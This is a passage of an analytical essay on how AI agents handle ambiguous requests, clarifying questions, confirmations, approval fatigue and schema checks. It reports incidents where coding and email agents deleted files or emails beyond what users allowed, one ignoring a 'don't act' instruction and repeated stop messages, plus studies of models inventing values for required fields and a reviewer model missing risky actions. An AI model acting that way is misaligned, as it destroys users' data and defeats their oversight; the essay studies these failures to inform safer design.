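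|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Both rewards were necessary. Without the "when" reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions, and it sometimes wrote both its question and the user's reply. With the "how" reward removed instead, it still asked for clarification on 76% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

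The full version also asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

The table also implies a threshold. If a question has probability p of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and answering directly earns −0.3p, so asking is better when p is above 1/3. By coincidence, the dinner with free cancellation has the same threshold, though the comparison is loose because an ambiguous request doesn't always lead to a wrong guess and the model also earns a reward for correct answers. For the dinner without free cancellation, the right threshold was 5%.

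None of the three methods adjusts its threshold for each request according to how much harm a mistake would do. Information gain measures how much the agent learns, not how much that information matters, so "seven" earns the same reward whichever restaurant she chose. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* suggests having the main agent or a separate controller decide whether the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden on the user. For now, the agent has to rely heavily on its instructions to make this decision.

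### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to putting the value of information into words. If the user's intent is unclear, a model should give an answer that works for several readings or make a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It should assume that users want what a reasonable person would want and avoid trivial questions. But an agent that can act should be more cautious and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

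The document also recommends agreeing early on what the agent may do and when it must stop to ask. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a summary of the dates, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections. This settles several questions in a single interruption and covers much the same information as a travel form.

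An agent can also make a wrong guess less harmful. If a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, OpenAI suggests offering to archive them instead, so the user can get them back. Choosing the restaurant with free cancellation had a similar effect in the dinner example, where it reduced the value of asking from 4 to 0.6.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. It adds that this guidance is partly a target and that current models don't follow it perfectly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a request to book a table for 31 June.

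Anthropic puts more weight on asking than OpenAI does. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic considers this a safety measure as well as a convenience, because an agent that stops when it is uncertain gives a person the chance to step in. The difference from OpenAI may be mostly one of emphasis, since the paper is a study of how people use agents and not a set of rules for models. Both companies want an agent to ask about an ambiguity that could do serious damage.

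### How often coding agents ask in practice

Anthropic's study also provides the best evidence from outside experiments. It covers about 500,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic JS, a software company, reports in a blog summary of the study that Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

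Claude also classified the reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in eight was for an unclear request, the main subject of the experiments above. A form with required fields could have collected missing details such as passwords at the start. But the largest group involves choices, such as between two ways to fix a bug, that often become visible only after someone has looked at the code. No form could have listed those choices in advance, so an agent that asks partway through can do something the old checks never did.

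The study can't show whether Claude asked at the right times, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary. Claude Code also has a mode for planning before it acts, which may have raised the figures. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked for some of that context.

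Most of these people were likely nearby, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but some turns lasted over 45 minutes. If an agent asks a question two minutes after its user has left for a 45-minute meeting, it has to wait 43 minutes for an answer. It can avoid some of this delay by asking before she leaves, or by working on other parts of the task while it waits.

### The burden on real people

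LHAW and all three training methods used a language model to play the user. A simulated user replies at once, already has the exact missing words and has no other work to resume, so these experiments may make asking look better than it is. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but leave measuring them to future work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a cooperative user who answers accurately.

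Loss of trust may be the most serious of these drawbacks, because it builds up over many requests. The CIGAsk figures imply three unnecessary questions for every two useful ones. At that rate, people could soon stop reading the questions.

Tests with simulated users can also understate the benefits of asking. The simulated user on MCP-Atlas was told to reveal only what the agent asked for, whereas a real customer asked for the number of people might add that her father uses a wheelchair. A simulated user also starts with a complete goal, but a real person may not realize she has a decision to make until a question, like an empty box on a form, prompts her to make it.

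The earlier figures give some idea of how burdensome questions would have to be before guessing became better. In the dinner example without free cancellation, the burden of a question could rise from 1 to almost 4 before that happened. For LHAW, if each question takes two minutes of a person's time, including the time to get back to other work, the busy executive would spend about five minutes for each additional task's worth of progress, which is worthwhile for most office work. The last 80 questions to the waiting user would take about 23 minutes per task, and for many tasks it would be quicker to let the agent guess and then fix the mistake.

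## Confirming before acting

An agent asks a clarifying question only when it knows it is unsure, so questions don't catch mistakes it doesn't suspect. A confirmation can catch them, because it shows the customer the agent's interpretation or planned action and lets her accept or correct it. Suppose the customer's calendar says "Dinner with Ana, 7 pm" and the agent prepares to book a table for two, but Ana is bringing her parents. If the customer reads "two people at 7 pm" before the agent books, she will probably spot the mistake.

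Confirmation lets the customer check the values before submission, as she could on a form, and catch a request that is valid but not what she wanted.

### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Until then, the listener may have missed it, noticed it without hearing the words, or heard the words without understanding them. An agent that receives a typed message has all the words, so it can fail only in understanding them.

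Listeners give negative evidence, such as a puzzled "What?", only when they notice a problem. Clark and Brennan argue that people therefore look for positive evidence too, such as a nod or a sensible reply. In one of their examples, Groucho Marx tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico thought he understood, so he would never have asked what Groucho meant, but his reply shows that he misunderstood.

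In a more ordinary example, a phone caller gives an address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", the listener repeats "Forty-one", and the caller corrects it. The listener had no doubt about the number, so only repeating it exposed the error. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time.

They also propose a principle of least collaborative effort, under which speaker and listener try to minimize their combined work, not just their own. Saying something rough and letting the listener help clarify it is often quicker than planning a perfect sentence. "A table for seven" is reasonable to say to someone who will reply "Seven o'clock?", but riskier to say to an agent that books without checking.

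How much evidence people need depends on what they are doing. Someone paying a deposit can't tolerate a misheard number the way friends chatting about dinner can.

### Four ways to confirm a booking

| Type | What the agent shows or asks | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "A table for two at 7 pm on Friday. Is that right?" | Say yes or correct it |
| Implicit confirmation | "Would you like your table for two at 7 pm on Friday to be inside or outside?" | Answer the new question, and object if a detail is wrong |
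| Read-back | "Your phone number is 555 0142?" | Compare each digit with the number she gave |
| Preview | The completed booking, with the date, time, party size, phone number and cancellation terms | Read it and click "Book" |

Implicit confirmation saves a turn because it checks one detail while asking for another. It resembles stating an assumption, except that the agent hasn't acted yet.

Read-back suits numbers, names and addresses, where the exact wording matters, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity. If the agent replies "A table for seven on Friday?", the customer will say yes whether she meant seven o'clock or seven people. Clark and Brennan describe a better technique, in which the listener describes the same thing differently. When one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. An agent should similarly replace "for seven" with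 "at 7 pm" or "for seven people".

A preview can include values the customer never mentioned, such as a party size the agent took from her calendar. The preview is most useful when it shows the booking exactly as the restaurant will receive it, because the agent's summary may differ from what it sends.

### When an implicit confirmation is wrong

Long before language models, phone systems had to confirm what callers wanted because the systems often misrecognised speech. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train timetable systems. One system mainly used implicit confirmation, and the other used only explicit confirmation.

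In one call, someone asked for a train from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller had to supply a day and correct the destination, but instead repeated both stations and added a time, eight o'clock. The system's next question gave the destination as Utrecht and the time as eight in the morning, but the caller meant eight in the evening.

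| | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply when the details were right | 1.68 words | 3.21 words |
| Average reply when a detail was wrong | 3.44 words | 7.12 words |
| No reply when the details were right | 0% | 3.4% |
| No reply when a detail was wrong | 2.6% | 10.3% |

A mistake roughly doubled the length of the reply in both cases, adding about four words after an implicit confirmation and two after an explicit one. The figures for silence are much less certain, since 10.3% is only three replies out of 29. The two systems also differed in other ways, including their voices. Krahmer and colleagues explain that correcting an implicit confirmation is hard because the caller has to deny something the question takes for granted.

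When an explicit confirmation contained a wrong detail, only 56.6% of callers said "no" or something similar. Others just gave the right detail, so an agent that asks "At seven?" has to treat "eight" as a correction.

Modern language models mishear less and can easily interpret "No, Reuver", so a conversation today would go better than these calls did. But when an agent's question about something else includes a wrong detail, the person still has to notice it. Agents also still make wrong default assumptions, such as that a caller wants to travel that day, and callers reacted to these in much the same way as to misheard words. The study doesn't show how often people miss these errors, because the main analysis left out 44 replies, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong detail.

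Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation if problems arise. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) fits this advice fairly well. Users of the speech system in that study preferred a final confirmation with fewer turns when nothing had gone wrong, and explicit confirmation when there was an error. For the dinner, an agent could show one preview at the end and check a detail separately only if the customer has already had to correct it.

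### Confirming the patient's identity

A person can click "yes" without reading the question. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from hospitals, where a doctor with several records open can order a drug for the wrong patient. Every field of such an order may be valid, and the drug may be what another patient needs.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter, 2013) reported a randomized trial of two ways to make doctors and other staff check that they had the right patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes three groups. One saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and could dismiss it with a single click. Another couldn't open the order screen until they had re-entered the patient's initials, gender and age. The control group had neither check.

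The researchers counted cases in which someone placed an order, quickly withdrew it, and then placed it for a different patient. This "retract-and-reorder" pattern usually means the person noticed a mistake. The single click reduced these events by about 16%, and re-entry by 41%. The measure misses errors that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous, but a check that prevents noticed errors probably also prevents some unnoticed ones.

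The click is the same whether the doctor has opened the right record or the wrong one, so people can do it out of habit. Initials differ between patients, so a doctor who has Mrs Lopez in mind but has opened Mr Chen's record will either type the wrong initials or have to look at his name. The trial can't separate the effect of the extra effort from the effect of engaging with the patient's details, because re-entry required both.

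Other hospital studies suggest that each matters. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) cites a study by Green and colleagues in which staff did not have to type anything but had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could close the box asking them to verify the patient. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% in the short term.

Photographs require no extra effort. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photo. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events when there was a photo. Neither study assigned photos at random, so patients with photos may have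 differed in other ways. Still, a photo is a sensible form of confirmation because a doctor can see at a glance that it shows the wrong person.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in Adelman and colleagues' trial. If one session in 1,000 involves the wrong patient, which is roughly the right scale, re-entry takes 110 minutes of staff time per 1,000 sessions and prevents 0.41 errors, or about four and a half hours for each error prevented. That much time may be justified for a dangerous drug, but it isn't for a dinner reservation.

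An agent can apply the same principle without making the customer type. It could replace the "OK" button with two buttons, "2 people at 7 pm" and "7 people, choose a time", so that she has to read them to know which one to press. This works only if the agent has thought of the other interpretation, so it suits ambiguous requests better than errors the agent doesn't suspect.

### How often people approve coding agents' requests

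Coding agents used to ask constantly for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with Anthropic's figure of 93% a few months earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader might still approve 97% of requests. To test whether people were checking the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

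The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many requests. Something similar happened when the Mizuho trader dismissed the warning.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the automated check the default in its product. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own files, they would still miss most of them.

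People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms users care about, whereas a permission request may show a line of code they can't easily read. Part of the difference must also come from taste, because people can reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach.

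Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes using a separate model to review an agent's actions so that the user is interrupted less. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. The separate model checks other actions before they run, and if it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

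In March, this check still let through 17% of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person can make a similar mistake by approving the description of an action without knowing everything the action will do.

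### Approving "delete the test copy"

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered his Reddit post, which is no longer online. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says his project analysed historical data on stock options.

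Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed account, based on the developer's own analysis. The developer had asked the agent to update a test copy of the project. An existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted what it found there. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy, and the agent then told the developer that it had broken something.

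If the agent had first asked, "May I delete the test copy?", the developer would almost certainly have said yes, because deleting it was a sensible way to do what he had asked. The agent understood the request but was wrong about what the script would do, and confirming the goal doesn't test that.

A preview of the files might have helped, but only if it showed their real locations. A file the script reaches through a junction appears to be inside the test copy, so a plain list of 55,550 file names could have looked fine. Almost anyone would have stopped after seeing a summary such as "7,332 files in the test copy and 48,218 in the working project". Software would have to produce those numbers by checking where each folder leads, because the agent didn't realize the folders were links.

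A user of Cursor, another coding tool, described a similar failure in a forum post, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*. The agent explained a problem and offered to fix it, and after he approved, it deleted about 128 GB from his main drive. By the agent's account, it had meant to remove one leftover folder, but misplaced quotation marks split the folder's path and the command deleted other data. Few people would have spotted the mistake even if they had seen the exact command.

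### An instruction the agent lost

An agent can also skip a confirmation that its user has asked for. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. In a message that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway.

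Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. She sent several messages over the next few minutes telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer to stop it, and that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

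Yue's instruction was only text in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the agent could read it and chose to follow it. Software could enforce the check instead, as it does with a form's required field. The email tool could refuse to delete anything until Yue clicked a button outside the conversation, so the emails would still be there even if the agent forgot or misread her instruction.

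A separate stop button would help for the same reason. Yue's "stop" messages went to the agent and could work only if it acted on them. A button that cuts off the agent's access to the inbox would work regardless of what the agent did.

The check doesn't ensure Yue pays attention, though. If the software asked about each of several thousand emails, she would soon click without reading, much like Anthropic's testers. It would be better to show her one list, grouped by sender or subject, and let the tool delete only the emails on the list she approves. Tying approval to particular items would also have limited the September deletion. If the developer had approved 7,332 files in the test copy, the software could have blocked the deletion of the other 48,218.

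### When undo or a trial run works better

People have to answer a confirmation every time, but they need undo only after a mistake. Suppose an agent marks 1,000 emails for deletion, ten of them by mistake (the figures are invented). Approving them one by one takes Yue 33 minutes at two seconds each, and if she is no more attentive than the testers, she catches one or two of the ten. If the agent instead moves all 1,000 to a folder that keeps them for a month, she can restore the ten in five minutes at 30 seconds each, but she has to notice they are missing before the month is over.

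Undo therefore works best when mistakes are easy to see and easy to reverse. By this reasoning, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, because version control keeps earlier versions of the files and lets the user review the changes.

That protection disappears if the agent can delete the earlier versions too, so an agent that can delete data shouldn't also be able to delete the backups. The developer in September used Git, a version control system, but its history was on the same computer and the script destroyed part of it. He had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The Cursor user did have backups, which probably made his loss much less serious. Tom's Hardware has covered a case in which Claude Code deleted a developer's database along with the snapshots that could have restored it.

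A trial run is more useful when it's hard to tell from a description what an action will do. The agent carries out the action on a copy, and the person or some software inspects the result. This would have exposed the misplaced quotation marks in the Cursor case, because most of the desktop would have been missing from the copy.

The test copy has to be separate from the real files, which is easy to get wrong. In the September case, the copy was meant to let the agent try out repairs safely, but the junctions connected it to the original working files. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site, adds that the developer had told the agent to leave those files alone, and that ten earlier jobs had gone well. In the accident that Tom's Hardware reported, a test of safeguards against deletion wiped the developer's actual home directory.

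The copy also has to resemble the original. Yue's test inbox was separate, but it was too small to trigger the compaction that lost her instruction. The agent followed the instruction there for a few weeks, but that didn't show that it would still have the instruction after reading thousands of emails.

Some actions cannot be undone or tried out first. An agent cannot unsend an email that the recipient has read, or book a non-refundable table as a test. For these actions, a preview is the best remaining option, provided that the agent uses previews rarely enough for people to read them. For the dinner with Ana, the preview should show "2 people, from your calendar" beside the cancellation fee, so that the customer can see which number is a guess and what a wrong guess would cost her.

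## Checking structured data behind a conversation

One objection to this argument is that agents haven't removed the input checks, because the restaurant's software still checks the agent's tool call against a schema. If so, premise 3 is true but harmless, since the software applies the same rules to the request a few seconds later.

The rules still catch a lot. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulated environment for tool calls, with a validator that checks each call before it runs and reports any rule the call breaks. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts errors by where software can detect them. The schemas alone can expose a made-up tool name or a missing field. They expose a mix-up between two tools only if the values don't fit the tool the agent called. If the restaurant has one tool for booking a table and another for joining the waiting list,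 and both take the same fields, the agent can call the wrong one and still pass the check.

The bigger change is in who fills in the fields. On the web page, the schema checked the customer's own entries. Now it checks what the model wrote, and her sentence never goes through it. An empty party-size box stops the customer until she decides, but a model can always produce a number. (People make up entries too, such as a false phone number, but they know they have done it.)

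### Made-up values that pass

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models fill in a required field when they lack the information for it. Thirteen models read social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies' text, and had to describe how people had reacted. The only honest answer was that the post didn't show this. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank for every field, or in a form with required fields and neither option.

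| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

*Share of answers that made up a reaction*

GPT-5.5's results most resemble the booking problem. In prose it nearly always replied that there was no information, but when the form gave it no way to say so, it made up a reaction in all 40 runs. Haiku made up a reaction in 0% of runs, but only because it refused to fill in the form every time. Refusing is honest, but a program expecting a completed form would treat it as a crash.

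The type of field also matters. In another test, the models read support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a list in all 20 runs, but it never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text box. A party-size field is like the list of moods, since neither lets the model enter that the answer is unknown. An instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of the six models that received it along with required fields.

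These models had nobody to ask, whereas a booking agent can write to the customer, and newer versions may behave better. The remedy still applies to bookings. The agent should first fill in its own record, which allows "unknown" in every field, and ordinary software should block the booking while any required field is unknown. The designer must also test whether the chosen model uses "unknown", since most of the open-weight models did not use that option.

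A list of allowed values is a good defence against invalid ones. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed a factory's quality data. Asked about problems at the bonding station, it made up an identifier for the station, got zero rows back and reported that the station's quality was excellent. *Template-as-Ontology* (2026) reports that when the schema didn't list the real identifiers, an agent made up identifiers in 31 of 72 queries. For example, it used "BOND-1" for a station called "S4". A list would have rejected "BOND-1", but it can't reject a made-up party size of 2, because 2 is a valid party size.

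Some models also make up values for optional fields. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty fields of a live search service, two models filled in a field whose value they had no way of knowing in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did so in 72 calls. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see. This seems to depend heavily on the model, so a designer can check for it before choosing one.

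Popular tests may encourage guessing. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined the conversations in BFCL, a leaderboard for tool calls. Some of its tasks leave out a value or a tool that the agent needs, but the scorer skips the turn where this happens, and the scripted user never answers questions. Liu and Han compared 223 of these requests with complete versions. GPT-5.4 attempted the action in 83.4% of the complete versions and held back in 78.0% of the incomplete ones, the best average of seven models, yet it came sixth on the official score. On tasks with a missing value, telling it not to ask questions doubled how often it went ahead without the value, from 11.4% to 22.8%, and raised its official score from 31.5% to 45.0%.

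### One row per field

A tool call contains values but no record of where they came from. Suppose the customer writes on Monday, "Book a table for seven on Friday." The restaurant charges for late cancellations, and its form now has a seating field with "inside" already selected.

The agent could record the source of each value in a table with one row per field, marking the value as stated, inferred, default or missing.

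| Field | Value | Mark | Source | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 11 December | Stated | "on Friday" | Go ahead |
| Time | 7 pm | Inferred | "for seven", which could also be the party size | Confirm |
| Party size | Unknown | Missing | Nothing in her message or records | Ask |
| Phone number | 555 0142 | Inferred | Her last three bookings | Go ahead |
| Seating | Inside | Default | The restaurant's form | Go ahead, but show it in the booking |

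The agent needs more than the mark to decide whether to interrupt her. The time and the phone number are both inferred, but strong evidence supports the phone number, and a mistake in it would rarely spoil the dinner. By the earlier estimate, the time has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost her a fee. The agent would also need to ask about the default if she had written that she wanted to sit in the sun.

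The agent can ask about both open rows in one message, such as "Is that 7 pm, and how many of you?" If she replies "No, seven of us", the agent marks the party size as stated and the time as missing, then asks about the time.

Software can check some of the marks. The system could require the agent to quote the customer's words for each stated value, and a simple program could confirm that the quotation appears in her message. This would catch "two people" if she never wrote it, but not a misreading of "seven", because that word is in her message.

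### Tracing values to their sources

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, a July 2026 paper, automates a similar check. Provenance means where something came from. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, stops each tool call that would change something and uses a language model to examine it in three stages.

1. Does the tool do something the request needs? If a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, a call that sends Daniel money fails.
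2. Does each value come from the request or from earlier tool results? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. The value doesn't have to appear word for word, so $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. Does the context support a different action equally well? If the user only says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so the system blocks both.

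If a is the set of fields and values in the call, and E is the available evidence, the central condition of the second stage is:

for every (p, v) in a, there is some e in E such that v for field p derives from e

A party size of 2 fails this condition because nothing in the customer's message supports it. A time of 7 pm meets the condition but fails the third stage, because her words could also mean a party of seven. The model's input in the third stage leaves out the proposed call, so the model can't simply generate reasons to support that call.

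The researchers tested the system on recorded tasks from two collections. From Agent-SafetyBench, they used only tasks with incomplete information. They labelled these recordings by hand and found 148 in which the agent had gone wrong and 34 in which it hadn't. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, supplied 62 failures and 326 successes. They used each of eleven models as the checker, and compared ProvenanceGuard with a plain prompt asking whether the action matched the request and with a single prompt describing all three provenance checks.

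| | Plain prompt | One provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: failures missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: good tasks interrupted | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: failures missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful tasks interrupted | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement on Agent-SafetyBench came from telling the model what to look for, which agrees with the earlier evidence that agents check better when someone prompts them to. The separate stages did more to reduce interruptions on WorkBench.

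GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed more failures on WorkBench with ProvenanceGuard than with the plain prompt (for GPT-5, 7.4% compared with 2.3%). Agent-SafetyBench had only 34 good tasks, too few to rule out a real increase in needless interruptions there. ProvenanceGuard also doesn't check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It relies on the agent's own plan, so an action can pass because it fits a mistaken plan. The recordings contained no plans, so GPT-5 had to reconstruct them from the actions.

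Interruptions would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where most tasks go well. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 go wrong (an invented figure). At the Agent-SafetyBench rates, the system would catch nearly all 5 but also interrupt about 14 of the 95 good ones. Roughly three in four interruptions would be unnecessary, and people might start approving them without reading. The checks cost only about one cent per task, but they took 7.5 seconds on a small local model.

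Default values are also hard to check. The formal definition takes evidence only from the request and earlier tool results, so the default "inside", which comes from the restaurant's schema, counts as having no source. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found a similar weakness in seven models that judge the values in tool calls. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On one test, the judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the judges could read the defaults in the schema and defaults were correct about as often as values from the conversation.

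Judges also make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong values. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that happened to occur earlier in a task and showed four judges the passages containing them. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, and the fourth accepted 2. "Seven" as a party size could get through in the same way, because a judge would find the word in the customer's message.

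Their remedy is to have another model read the whole history and write down the expected value and its source before it receives the proposed value. The judge then compares the two values. This worked better than gathering evidence as ProvenanceGuard does, for all four judges on all three tests. But when the researchers replaced the expected value with a wrong one, the judges often followed it, so the customer depends on the model that writes the expected values. The largest judge had 27 billion parameters, and a leading model might do better.

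### Filling slots and restricting words

Checking a finished tool call finds problems late, whereas an older design, slot filling, collects the values one at a time. The program keeps a list of slots, like a form's required fields, and fills what it can from the person's first message. It then asks about each empty slot and stores the answer, until all are filled. The Dutch train timetable systems worked much like this, asking for stations, a day and a time.

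Slot filling restores the required-field check almost exactly, because ordinary software decides when all the required values have been collected. A language model makes the process less tedious because it can extract several values from one sentence, but the model can still put a value in the wrong slot or make one up.

Models can ask for missing facts quite well when the task makes clear which facts they need. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models that sort reports of patient safety incidents, and includes 1,362 cases with a missing fact. In these cases, the leading Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models averaged about one question per case, which is the right number. Some other models often skipped the question, and Llama 3.1 8B usually asked four or more questions but seldom about the missing fact. Unclear answers are harder to handle. In *Dynamic benchmarking framework for LLM-based conversational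 data capture* (2025), an agent that could ask follow-up questions filled every field correctly for ordinary users, but got only 60% right for users who answered ambiguously.

Constrained decoding works at a lower level. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the schema and scales up the rest. *OmniStruct* (2025) notes that this can guarantee a valid answer even if the model doesn't fully understand the required format. If p(x) is the original probability of an allowed token x, and α is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability is:

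p′(x) = p(x) / α

Suppose the customer hasn't given a party size. Without a schema, the model would write "unknown" with probability 90%, 2 with probability 6%, 4 with 3% and 7 with 1% (invented figures, treating each answer as one token). The schema allows only whole numbers from 1 to 12, so the valid answers have a total probability of 10% (α = 0.10). After these are scaled up to total 100%, the model writes 2 with probability 60%, 4 with 30% and 7 with 10%. The call is now certain to be valid, but it no longer shows that "unknown" was the most likely answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that the distortion grows as α shrinks.

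Allowing "unknown" would fix this example, but real models don't always choose it. Usman ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding that allowed the answer "insufficient evidence". In about 200 runs, the models never gave that answer in the field for people's feelings, though two sometimes gave it in a less important field.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked three small Qwen models to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request, in English and Korean. The models were better at picking the right tool with constrained decoding than when they wrote freely. But constrained decoding reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. Some of the drop came from limiting the answer to one line, which left no room to explain. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the effect may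 differ in size for the models people use for bookings.

### Sending the question to the person

A schema does its old job again if a person fills in the fields. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for this called elicitation, which Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in June 2025. The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. For a booking, it would work like this:

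1. The agent calls the booking tool without a party size.
2. The restaurant's server replies that it needs more input, and sends a short message and a schema for the missing field.
3. The customer's app turns the schema into a small form.
4. She fills it in and accepts, declines, or closes it without choosing.
5. The app repeats the original call with her answer attached.

The schema can now check the customer's own entry. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires apps to let people review and change their answers before sending them. It also bars servers from using these forms to request passwords or payment credentials. Instead, the server has to send the person to a web page where the agent's app can't see what she enters.

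This fails if the agent has already put a 2 in the party-size field, because the server receives a complete call and so doesn't ask the customer. The restaurant could prevent the agent from filling in that field and always ask the customer, but then it would also ask people who had already clearly written "a table for two".

MCP limits the forms to text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, with no nested fields. A rule such as "outside tables only before 9 pm" would therefore need a separate check on the server. The forms can also have default values, which apps that support them should fill in beforehand. The customer might then accept a prefilled 2 without noticing, just as some doctors accepted default doses.

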